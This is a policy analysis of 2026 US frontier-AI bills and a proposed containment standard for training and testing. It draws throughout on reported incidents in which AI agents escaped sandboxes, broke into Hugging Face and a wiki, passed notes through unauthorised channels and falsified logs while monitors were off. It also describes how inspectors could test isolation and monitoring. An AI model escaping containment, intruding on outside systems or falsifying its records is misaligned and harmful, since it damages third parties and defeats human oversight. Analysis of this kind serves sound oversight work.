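The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* set out the terms of the June draft. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also compares the draft with state laws. Both versions define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
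|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Compliance audit: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending across three years. IVO assessment: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| How often | Every six months | Compliance yearly; IVO assessment at least every six months |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, but the harm must come from a single incident |
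| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement, if there is such a risk |
| Internal use | Safety plan covers it; developers can report its risks confidentially | Safety plan and IVO assessment cover it; developers send the government a risk summary, normally every three months |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same; up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
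| State laws | Overrides laws on AI model development for three years | Overrides duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who report violations of federal AI law | No provision |

The new thresholds change who is covered. A company with $600 million in revenue and modest spending on AI would have needed an IVO under the June draft but needs no audit under the July bill. A laboratory that spends $2 billion on AI development and earns $60 million would have needed no audit under the June draft but needs a yearly compliance audit under the July bill. A developer that spends billions but has no revenue needs no audit under either version, though the July bill would still make it report serious incidents. That gap matters for containment because a model can escape before its developer has earned any money from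 it. According to the LessWrong post, the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law will no longer cover some of those models.

The Hugging Face breach explains few of these changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* dates the bill's release to 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public about the breach. The sponsors had by then spent seven weeks revising their draft. The breach did give them a new argument. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Rep. Erin Houchin cited the breach as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

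### Whether the July bill would have covered the breach

OpenAI might not have had to report the breach. The July bill lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is the theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights, which nobody has reported in this case. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A third is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This category fits poorly because the agents mostly tried to trick an automated scorer.

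That leaves "loss of control", which the bill does not define. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it could have ended the runs at any time. Officials could have replied that for a week OpenAI did not know there was anything to end.

The 72 hours start when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI went public within about two days of linking its agents to the Hugging Face incident, so it would have met the deadline. The duty might have mattered more for the German website, which OpenAI officials had reportedly known about for weeks before outsiders exposed it. Even then, OpenAI would have reported to the Commerce Department, and the bill does not require a developer to warn the organisation that its agents have broken into.

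The size limit is a bigger problem. An IVO assesses only catastrophic risk, so an agent that evades its developer's control counts only if it could foreseeably cause harm on that scale. The June draft did not require the harm to come from one incident, so many smaller harms could arguably have added up. The July wording does require this, so a developer's agents could break into a company like Hugging Face every month without reaching the threshold. A sensible IVO would treat each break-in as evidence that a much larger one was foreseeable, but a developer could dispute that.

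The bill covers unreleased models better. It applies the safety plan to every frontier model a large developer has, and it extends the IVO's work to internal use. Both provisions would have covered the research model behind most of the attack if its training had used enough computing power.

### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one, has caused the most argument. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan proposed narrower preemption in June. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty, and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough".

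Their draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would have spared laws on how people use AI, but the two kinds of law are hard to separate. Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court threw out a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which California had no power to do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be overridden if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Roll Call reported in June that Trahan's office had acknowledged the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data.

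Bullock was more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks grew. He called the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed, but judged the whole package worse than nothing because it would preempt state laws. He would have accepted a trade in which states gave up their rules on transparency, audits and incident reports in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects.

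The July bill comes close to offering that trade. It overrides state duties in those three areas only and leaves states free to protect minors and enforce general laws against AI companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets.

But the July version has no expiry date. Under the June version, both the preemption and the federal audit and reporting duties would have ended after three years, forcing Congress to revisit the subject. Bullock feared that Congress would lock in a framework designed for 2026, and the July bill makes that more likely in these three areas.

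The July bill's ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, a year before the first federal safety plans are due and even longer before the first IVO assessments. In the meantime, California might be unable to enforce its own law. However, the bill forbids "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a law already in force is not new.

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge called it "the best proposal (so far)", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the loss of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The second objection is hard to answer,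 because a regulator that depends on auditors paid by the companies needs some other source of information, and employees are the obvious one.

### Opposition from Democrats, industry and the White House

The House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy opposed the June draft within hours, saying it "does not meet the enormity" of the moment (quoted in McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock replied that no other federal bill did either, and that most were notable for their inoffensiveness. The sponsors answered mainly by pointing to the need for votes. They had presented the draft as the start of a conversation and argued that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, called the July bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass in this Congress. The bill's definitions fit the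 breach poorly, which gives the Commission's complaint some support.

Industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter reported at the time that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. The sponsors have offered industry a single national standard, and in July they reserved the heaviest duties for the companies that spend the most. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said this would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". It does, and it should leave OpenAI and Anthropic in the top tier.

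The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August, Subramanyam pushed for a September committee session to amend and vote on the bill. In response to the breach, he also wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

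## Bills that make release depend on testing or approval

Five proposals in Congress would require frontier models to be tested or licensed before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to test models before release. Another bill would give an AI Safety Board access to a model for 45 days before release. Senator Maria Cantwell has published principles for federal standards and testing. In the first week of December 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

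None of these bills had become law by 4 December 2026, and any that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Next year's negotiations will probably start from these texts.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised version of the FRONTIER Act from Trahan that no longer overrides stronger state laws. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte, who co-led the original, is not formally on it.

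### Testing first, standards later

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, almost ten months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an evaluation programme, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has secure computers and staff with security clearances.

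According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, any developer whose system crossed a threshold of training compute would have to take part in testing. The tests would include red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and third-party evaluations. A developer that refused could not put the model on the market or publish its weights, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

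It is less clear how well a model would have to do in the tests. The purposes clause of U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) presents the programme as a way to give lawmakers "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary" for oversight. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would base the plan on what the tests had shown about behaviour such as self-replication and scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. This appears milder than the account in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), which describes the bill as keeping a model out of commerce until it meets safety criteria.

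The bill requires developers to have their models tested but does not seem to set a standard the models must meet before release. If the department found that a model copied itself to other servers whenever it could, the developer and, eventually, Congress would learn of it. The developer could probably still release the model, though few companies would want to do so with that finding on record.

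The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, supports the bill partly because of this later plan. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the inclusion of a new federal agency and even nationalisation among the options, which is unusual for a bill sponsored by a Republican senator. Because the bill leaves these options to a later plan, Congress would have to pass a second law before anyone could refuse a release on safety grounds.

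The bill might have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because whether a developer must take part depends on how much computing power it uses. OpenAI never meant to release the model, so if the bill had applied, only the daily fine would have put pressure on the company, not the ban on deployment.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day of introduction. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal used the summer's break-ins to press congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported their letter on 15 September, along with resistance from House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump. Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world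 a hoax. Having a sponsor from each party helps the bill, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

### A fixed window, federal standards and a licence

The AI Safety Board bill would have given its tester a fixed 45 days, compared with the 30 days in Trump's June order. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill in September 2026. Like the June order's window, the bill's testing period would not have covered any model that its developer planned to keep in-house.

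Cruz has said he would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, and he wants any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her six-point framework on 7 October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, would set safety standards for frontier models and update them as the risks change. The framework lists agents "escaping secure testing environments" among the dangers the standards should address. Systems that have dangerous capabilities, or that can improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls, would get closer review.

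The government and third parties would then test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers were complying. Continuous testing suits containment better than a single examination. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that attacked Hugging Face ran with reduced safeguards, so a certificate for the ordinary model would not have covered them. A tester who returned after each significant change might have examined the setup that failed.

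But Cantwell has not written a bill yet. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement would have to be negotiated and could include civil or criminal penalties. The framework is a large change from a bill she co-sponsored earlier in 2026, under which CAISI would develop voluntary testing standards. If her party's win in November makes her chair of the Commerce Committee, she will have much more say over which AI bills advance.

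Schiff, a California Democrat, went further on 3 December with the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Private IVOs would do the testing, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and argued that only legislation could impose them on every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

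A private tester's report would have greater consequences if a developer needed it to get a licence. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an unfavourable IVO report would embarrass a developer and oblige it to respond. Under a licensing law, the same report could block a product launch while rivals gained customers. The developer would have more reason both to fix the problem and to look for a lenient IVO.

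Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach. This fairly describes how much influence the White House has over releases, but the administration's June order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and the government has never published the threshold it uses. A statute would normally give a company a published rule and a way to challenge a refusal in court. Anthropic had neither when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict its models in June.

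The table compares the Hawley–Blumenthal, Cantwell and Schiff proposals with the SAFE AI Act.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Cantwell framework | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department, with third parties | Government and third-party groups | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the company |
| At what stage | Before a model goes on the market or its weights are published | Continuously | Before release | Before internal use, and again before release |
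| For which risks | Weapons, self-replication, scheming, automated AI development | Catastrophic risks, including loss of control and escapes from test environments | Dangers from the most advanced models | Serious dangers to the public, and runaway growth in capabilities |
| Against what standard | None at first; the department recommends standards within 360 days | NIST standards | Set under a new Commerce Department regulator | Government safety standards |
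| Who decides | Congress, later | Left to negotiation | Federal government | Secretary of Commerce can block release |
| If the tester runs out of time | Release is probably still allowed, if taking part is enough | Testing has no end date | Release waits for approval, unless the law sets a deadline | Deployment waits for the test, unless the law sets a deadline |
| When the duty begins | Programme starts within 90 days of enactment | No bill yet | Unclear | After 18 months for most duties; emergency orders almost at once |

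### What the SAFE AI Act would do

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are Beyer of Virginia and Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Maloy of Utah, a Republican. It was the only one of the three frontier AI bills under discussion in early December with sponsors from both parties. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs complained that companies "write their own rules while their own models break out of test environments".

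Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the three bills. Like the others, it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, but its remaining provisions are more unusual.

**Evaluators inside companies.** Government staff would work inside the AI companies and test models there, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Someone who works in the building sees ordinary practice as well as what the company prepares for visitors. METR's reviewers arrived only after the breach, on OpenAI's terms. A resident evaluator could have asked in May why agents were leaving notes on an internal software service. Resident evaluators may come to share the company's point of view, a risk the nuclear commission addresses by limiting how long an inspector may stay at one plant.

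The evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it internally as well as before release. This would close the biggest gap in the June order, since OpenAI staff were using the unreleased research model for their own work. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups had also asked for models to be examined before deployment "both internally and externally", against standards written by the government rather than the companies. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Knowledge. Public Knowledge had earlier praised the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

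Models would have to meet those government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In June, the Commerce Secretary restricted Anthropic's models on contested technical grounds. The sponsors promise due process, but how much that protects companies will depend on whether the Secretary must publish reasons and how quickly a company can appeal.

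Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their frontier models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. A company can measure an input such as computing power before training starts. Capabilities are harder to limit, because a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. A limit on capabilities might therefore require a company to stop training and call in the evaluators if a model's score on hacking tests rises by more than an agreed amount.

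These limits are mainly meant to control recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Containment is a separate reason for them, because a sandbox that holds one model may not hold the next, and engineers need time to find out whether it will. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. Until there is, limits on computing power will be easier to enforce than limits on capability.

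**Human oversight.** CAISI could also require a company to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues interpret as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. The effect would depend on what counts as "meaningful". An engineer who approves 400 changes a day without reading them is technically overseeing the work. In June, OpenAI's staff looked into an alarm and let the run continue. More human involvement would have helped only if those people had understood what they saw, or had instructions to stop when they didn't.

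Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face breach fits this description almost exactly. Unlike the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the rule would not require intent. Nor would evaluators have to predict how a model will escape, because the developer would pay for the damage however it happened. But the rule might not change much, because ordinary damages for a breach like that one, where 41 servers had to be cleaned, would be very small compared with what a frontier developer spends on training.

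The Secretary could issue emergency orders halting a model almost as soon as the bill became law, in cases of what Jacobs calls "serious and immediate danger". Most other duties would begin 18 months later, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast.

The delay is long, but the largest developers could have waited about as long for their first IVO under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act also does not preempt stronger state laws, so those laws would stay in effect while the federal government wrote its standards.

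### One model's path from training to release

Suppose the SAFE AI Act becomes law on 1 July 2027 and most of its duties take effect 18 months later, on 1 January 2029. That month, a company starts training a model called Alder. Several details below, such as the size of the limits, are invented because CAISI would have to set them.

CAISI has told the company to declare in advance how much computing power the training run will use, and to pause if Alder's score on hacking tests more than doubles between checkpoints. In March the score triples. The company pauses training, the evaluators examine the model, and the company resumes after engineers strengthen the sandbox.

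In April the company wants its engineers to use Alder for writing code, which is internal deployment, so the evaluators test it first. They give several copies of Alder a task that refers to a missing file. One copy asks the others for help by leaving a note in a channel it has no permission to use, so Alder fails the test. The company retrains it, and it passes in June. Engineers begin using it, but a person has to review any change Alder makes to the code that will train its successor.

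In August the company applies the standards again for the public version, which has different instructions and tools. The evaluators find nothing alarming, the Secretary does not object, and the company releases Alder in September. In November a customer asks Alder to research drug prices, and Alder gets past the access controls on a hospital's server and copies private files. The company reports the incident, and the hospital can claim compensation without proving that anybody intended the intrusion. If Alder were spreading from that server to others, the Secretary could order the company to halt it.

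The weak point in this story is the period from January to April. Modern training gives a model tools and tasks, so Alder was already acting as an agent before the first compulsory test. The April test also carried a risk of escape, because requiring testing before deployment does not make the testing itself safe. OpenAI's agents broke out during training and testing. The resident evaluators might notice a badly built sandbox, but the bill would help more if CAISI's standards directly covered training and test environments.

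If the company had started in January 2028 and released Alder that September, it would have faced none of these checks except the threat of an emergency order.

### OpenAI's call for a gate

OpenAI has also asked for compulsory testing. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a proposal that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, published on 9 September. The proposal called for "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment, meaning tests of whether a model does what its developers intend. It also called for common protocols for testing and independent assessment, compulsory monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls.

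The list matches OpenAI's failures that summer fairly well. The company's monitors were off during the cyber tests, and it was slow to connect its agents to the attack. An alignment test also addresses the problem more directly than the June order's benchmark of hacking ability, because skilled hackers include both the agents that attacked Hugging Face and models that stay within their instructions.

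OpenAI's position seems to have hardened over the summer. In June it had proposed a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release, but the evaluation could not stop the release. Khan noticed a second weakness in that plan, which let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later Anthropic published a plan, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed testing.

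The word "gate" suggests OpenAI now accepts that a model should not be deployed if it fails evaluation. How much OpenAI is conceding depends on who judges the result and whether "deployment" includes internal use. If a company ran and graded its own evaluation, the gate would be close to what companies already do under their own safety policies.

### Whether the government could do the testing

Placing ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost $12.5 million a year, at $250,000 per evaluator for salary and overheads. This is more than CAISI's entire budget of $10 million. If testing is compulsory and the office running it has too few staff, it will either delay every model or approve models without testing them properly.

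The money needed is small by the industry's standards, so this is mostly an objection to passing a testing law without funding it. Hiring is harder than funding. Khan argues that evaluating a frontier model requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and people with the developers' expertise, none of which the government currently has. But she thinks it could acquire them, and suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from nothing.

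The strongest argument for private testers is more about knowledge than money. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the *Washington Examiner* that favours IVOs, argues that Congress should not just pay CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". Evaluators can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The article predicts that licensed IVOs will draw investment into the science of measurement, which now depends on a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, working with whatever access they can negotiate.

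This is a good reason to fund more testers. It is a weaker reason to prefer private ones, because an IVO without a reliable test is no better off than a civil servant without one. It also counts against licensing by anybody, because an official who can't say what would make a model safe will struggle to justify a refusal in court and may end up approving any model with no obvious fault. But preventing some of the 2026 failures did not require new science. For example, a checklist would have caught the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests.

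Cantwell's aide proposed that national security experts in government test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, and that third parties test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division makes sense for containment, because testers need access to a company's systems far more than access to government secrets. The government would still need enough expertise to tell a good third-party report from a bad one.

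### Delay

Johnson worries that heavy rules would "smother American innovation", and making developers wait for approval is the most direct way they could do so. A bill has to specify what happens if a tester misses the deadline. If the developer may then release the model, as in OpenAI's June plan, it has an incentive to send its documents late and wait for the deadline to pass. If the model can't be released until someone approves it, an agency can block it indefinitely by failing to act. A compromise would be to pause the deadline whenever the developer owed the tester information, and to allow the agency one extension if it published its reasons.

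While a model awaits approval for release, its developer can keep using it internally, possibly for months, and most of the 2026 failures happened in internal systems. Requiring a licence only for public release could therefore lengthen the period of greatest risk. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement has this problem unless the Act's other provisions cover internal use. The SAFE AI Act addresses it by requiring testing before internal deployment too, but this delays the company's own research.

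Standards can also go out of date while a regulator writes them. Khan notes that an agency can't rewrite binding requirements at will. It normally has to publish a draft, take comments and explain each change. Those steps protect companies from arbitrary rules and the public from rules written quietly with industry, but they take time. Embedded evaluators could partly avoid this delay. The standard could say that agents must not reach systems outside the sandbox, and the evaluators could change the tests as models learned new ways to reach them.

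### Large companies and startups

Startups often can't afford the kind of compliance department that a developer with thousands of staff can. Stanciuc said of OpenAI's proposal that a company asking for regulation usually has a particular kind in mind. Khan compares audits and mandatory evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. She thinks whether these requirements protect incumbents depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

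Trump made nearly the opposite complaint in September, when he wrote that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders. Both complaints could be true of different rules, but one set of rules probably couldn't both ruin OpenAI and secure its dominance.

A threshold based on training compute exempts most startups because few can afford to cross it. OpenAI's September proposal would base duties on capability instead, so it would also cover a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. That would improve safety but burden the company. Under the MONITOR Act, a startup would have to pay an IVO, whereas taxpayers could pay for the government evaluator under the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act should therefore cost startups less in fees, but its liability rule is riskier for them than for large companies, because a judgment that OpenAI could easily pay might bankrupt a smaller firm.

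### Models whose weights are published

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them, and many researchers and small companies depend on these models. Developers cannot recall published weights, so testing before release is more valuable for these models than for those that stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic's proposed power to reverse a deployment and an emergency order addressed to the developer would both have little effect once thousands of people had copies.

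The Hawley–Blumenthal bill treats publishing a model as deploying it, so a developer would have to take part in the testing programme before publishing. Cantwell's framework calls for standards that cover open models but leaves their content to NIST.

A strict approval rule could stop developers from publishing models at all. Users can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, so a cautious evaluator would have to ask how the model might behave after anyone's modifications, and no developer can answer that with confidence. One possible response is to focus the test on what the model can do without safeguards. A model that still could not break out of a well-built sandbox would be safe to publish in this respect. Otherwise, the evaluator would refuse approval, and the developer would have no obvious way to overcome the refusal.

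Liability is hard to assign for the same reason. If someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and runs it in a poorly built sandbox from which it attacks a hospital, both the developer and the user contributed to the harm. Making the developer fully liable would probably stop American companies from publishing model weights, but exempting developers would give them a reason to publish their riskiest models instead of selling access to them. An American licensing law also couldn't stop foreign developers from posting weights online, so people in the United States could still run agents built on untested models.

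## What a containment standard would require

A containment standard would specify how a developer must confine a model, whatever tests had shown about what the model can do or tends to do. Even a model that had passed every evaluation would have to run on an isolated network, with someone on duty who could stop it.

Such a standard could have applied to OpenAI's research model in May 2026, while the company was still training it and had no plan to release it. It would also make testing safer. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* points out that researchers may switch off a model's safeguards to measure its abilities, and that if the test environment then fails, the model could use those abilities on real systems. It lists Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models have recently escaped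 their limits during evaluations.

### Who sets the rules now

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a binding technical standard for confining frontier models during training and testing. The American bills that might produce one, including the SAFE AI Act, under which the government would set standards, have not passed. The EU's Code of Practice includes security measures, but companies may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. Britain also lacks a binding standard. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten things missing from the country's AI rules, including "enforceable containment".

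Developers therefore set their own rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same day, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. The sequence is sensible, but OpenAI already had sandboxes in July, and no outsider had the right to inspect them.

The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September objected to this arrangement. Its 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, and five individual signatories wanted the government, not the companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They accused companies of releasing products that endangered users and of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They also asked Congress to let states go further than any federal standard. The letter did not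 specify what the standards should contain, which probably made it easier for such a varied group to agree.

Companies can argue that they know their own systems better than officials do. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments build on standards already emerging in industry while keeping authority over the requirements. That would save time, but the companies that know most about sandboxes would also have to pay for better ones, so officials would need enough expertise to recognize when industry's draft standard was too easy to meet.

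### What the standard could contain, and how to inspect it

Most of a containment standard's requirements could come from ordinary computer security, and an inspector could check them without working out what a model is trying to do.

The obvious starting point is network isolation. A sandbox would have no outside connections by default, and the developer would have to justify each exception in writing. Internal services would count as outside connections, because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software. An inspector could compare the approved exceptions with the network's actual settings, then test whether a harmless program in the sandbox can reach a server the inspector controls, which would show that the isolation had failed.

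That simple check would have found the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but not the unknown software flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July. Because any one barrier can fail, a good standard would require another behind it, and the inspector would repeat the check with the first barrier switched off. Agents also need isolation from each other, as OpenAI's message boards showed. The inspector could start two copies of a model and see whether one can read anything the other has written.

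Passwords and digital keys inside a sandbox should also open only what the task requires and expire when it ends. An inspector could list every credential that a program in the sandbox can find and try each one to see what it opens. Tighter limits might have kept OpenAI's agents from gaining administrator access to the company's own machines, but they would not have affected the Hugging Face credentials, which were on the public web and outside OpenAI's control.

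CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what the agent may do with it. It wants authority to shrink each time one agent delegates work to another. Limits on what agents may do matter most when the agents need the web for their work. OpenAI's agents had permission to browse when they took over the German wiki, so isolation was irrelevant. A rule that let them read pages but not edit them would have addressed the problem directly.

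The developer would also have to log each agent's commands, network traffic and chain of thought, and store the logs where no agent could alter them. This precaution is reasonable because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records in July. Logs are of little use unless somebody acts on them, and OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were off. An inspector could test the monitoring by having a program attempt something forbidden but harmless and timing how long a person takes to respond. This test could reveal that a documented monitor wasn't running, which a document review would miss.

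Someone who did not build the test environment should check it before each major run and after each change. The inspector could compare the dates of the checks and the changes, and repeat a random sample of the checks. The standard would also have to specify who is responsible when the environment belongs to another company, as it did in Anthropic's case. Otherwise the developer and the contractor could each assume the other had checked it.

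A run also needs a person on duty with the authority to halt it without asking the research team. That authority alone would not have been enough at OpenAI, because staff investigated the June alarm and advised that the run could continue. A standard could leave less to judgment by setting the stopping conditions in advance. For example, any unapproved contact with an outside address would end the run, and the developer could restart it only after explaining how the contact happened. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July without understanding the message board. Inspectors could hold unannounced drills and review the decisions made after past alarms.

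Finally, the developer would have to warn, within a fixed number of hours, any organisation whose systems its agents had entered. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions themselves. The deadline could only run from when the developer discovered the intrusion, so a company with poor logs could easily excuse its failure to send a warning. An inspector could look for missing warnings by comparing the company's outgoing traffic with the warnings it had sent.

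These requirements would slow some research. A developer can train an agent to browse using stored copies of web pages, but the agent may then behave differently on the live web, where pages change and submitting a form has real effects. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for its own test. Banning live access altogether would rule out such tests, so a standard would probably need different rules for different models and tasks.

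### Work by NIST and European standards bodies

In the United States, the closest official work is at NIST, which is writing "overlays" that adapt its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems (SP 800-53) to AI. Vaughan (2026), in *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, expected these between late 2026 and 2027, with separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. The overlays build on least privilege, a control that gives a system only the rights each task needs. Vaughan takes this to mean limiting which files a coding agent can open, which network addresses it can contact and which tools it can use.

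These overlays could supply much of the text on isolation and credentials. The catalogue is mandatory for federal agencies, but a private company training its own model can ignore it unless Congress or a regulator adopts it.

CAISI also asked the public in January 2026 for advice on securing AI agents. Advice for organisations that use agents may not suit the companies that train them, whose models are newer and sometimes run without safeguards. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* proposes development standards for frontier companies and separate deployment standards for institutions that use agents. Veterans of the first Trump administration founded the institute, which presents security as a way to speed up adoption. This argument may persuade some Republicans who would dismiss one based on the risk of catastrophe.

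The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than for the sandboxes in which frontier models are trained. Once the EU formally publishes one of these harmonised standards, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, came closer to a containment standard in 2025 with baseline security requirements for AI, which include giving a system only the permissions it needs. Following them is voluntary, and they deal mainly with attacks on AI systems.

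The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to align them with the publication of the standards, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). A containment law that depended on a future standard could be delayed in the same way. Congress could avoid this by writing a few basic requirements into the law, such as working monitors and a tested network barrier.

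### A hazard scale for models

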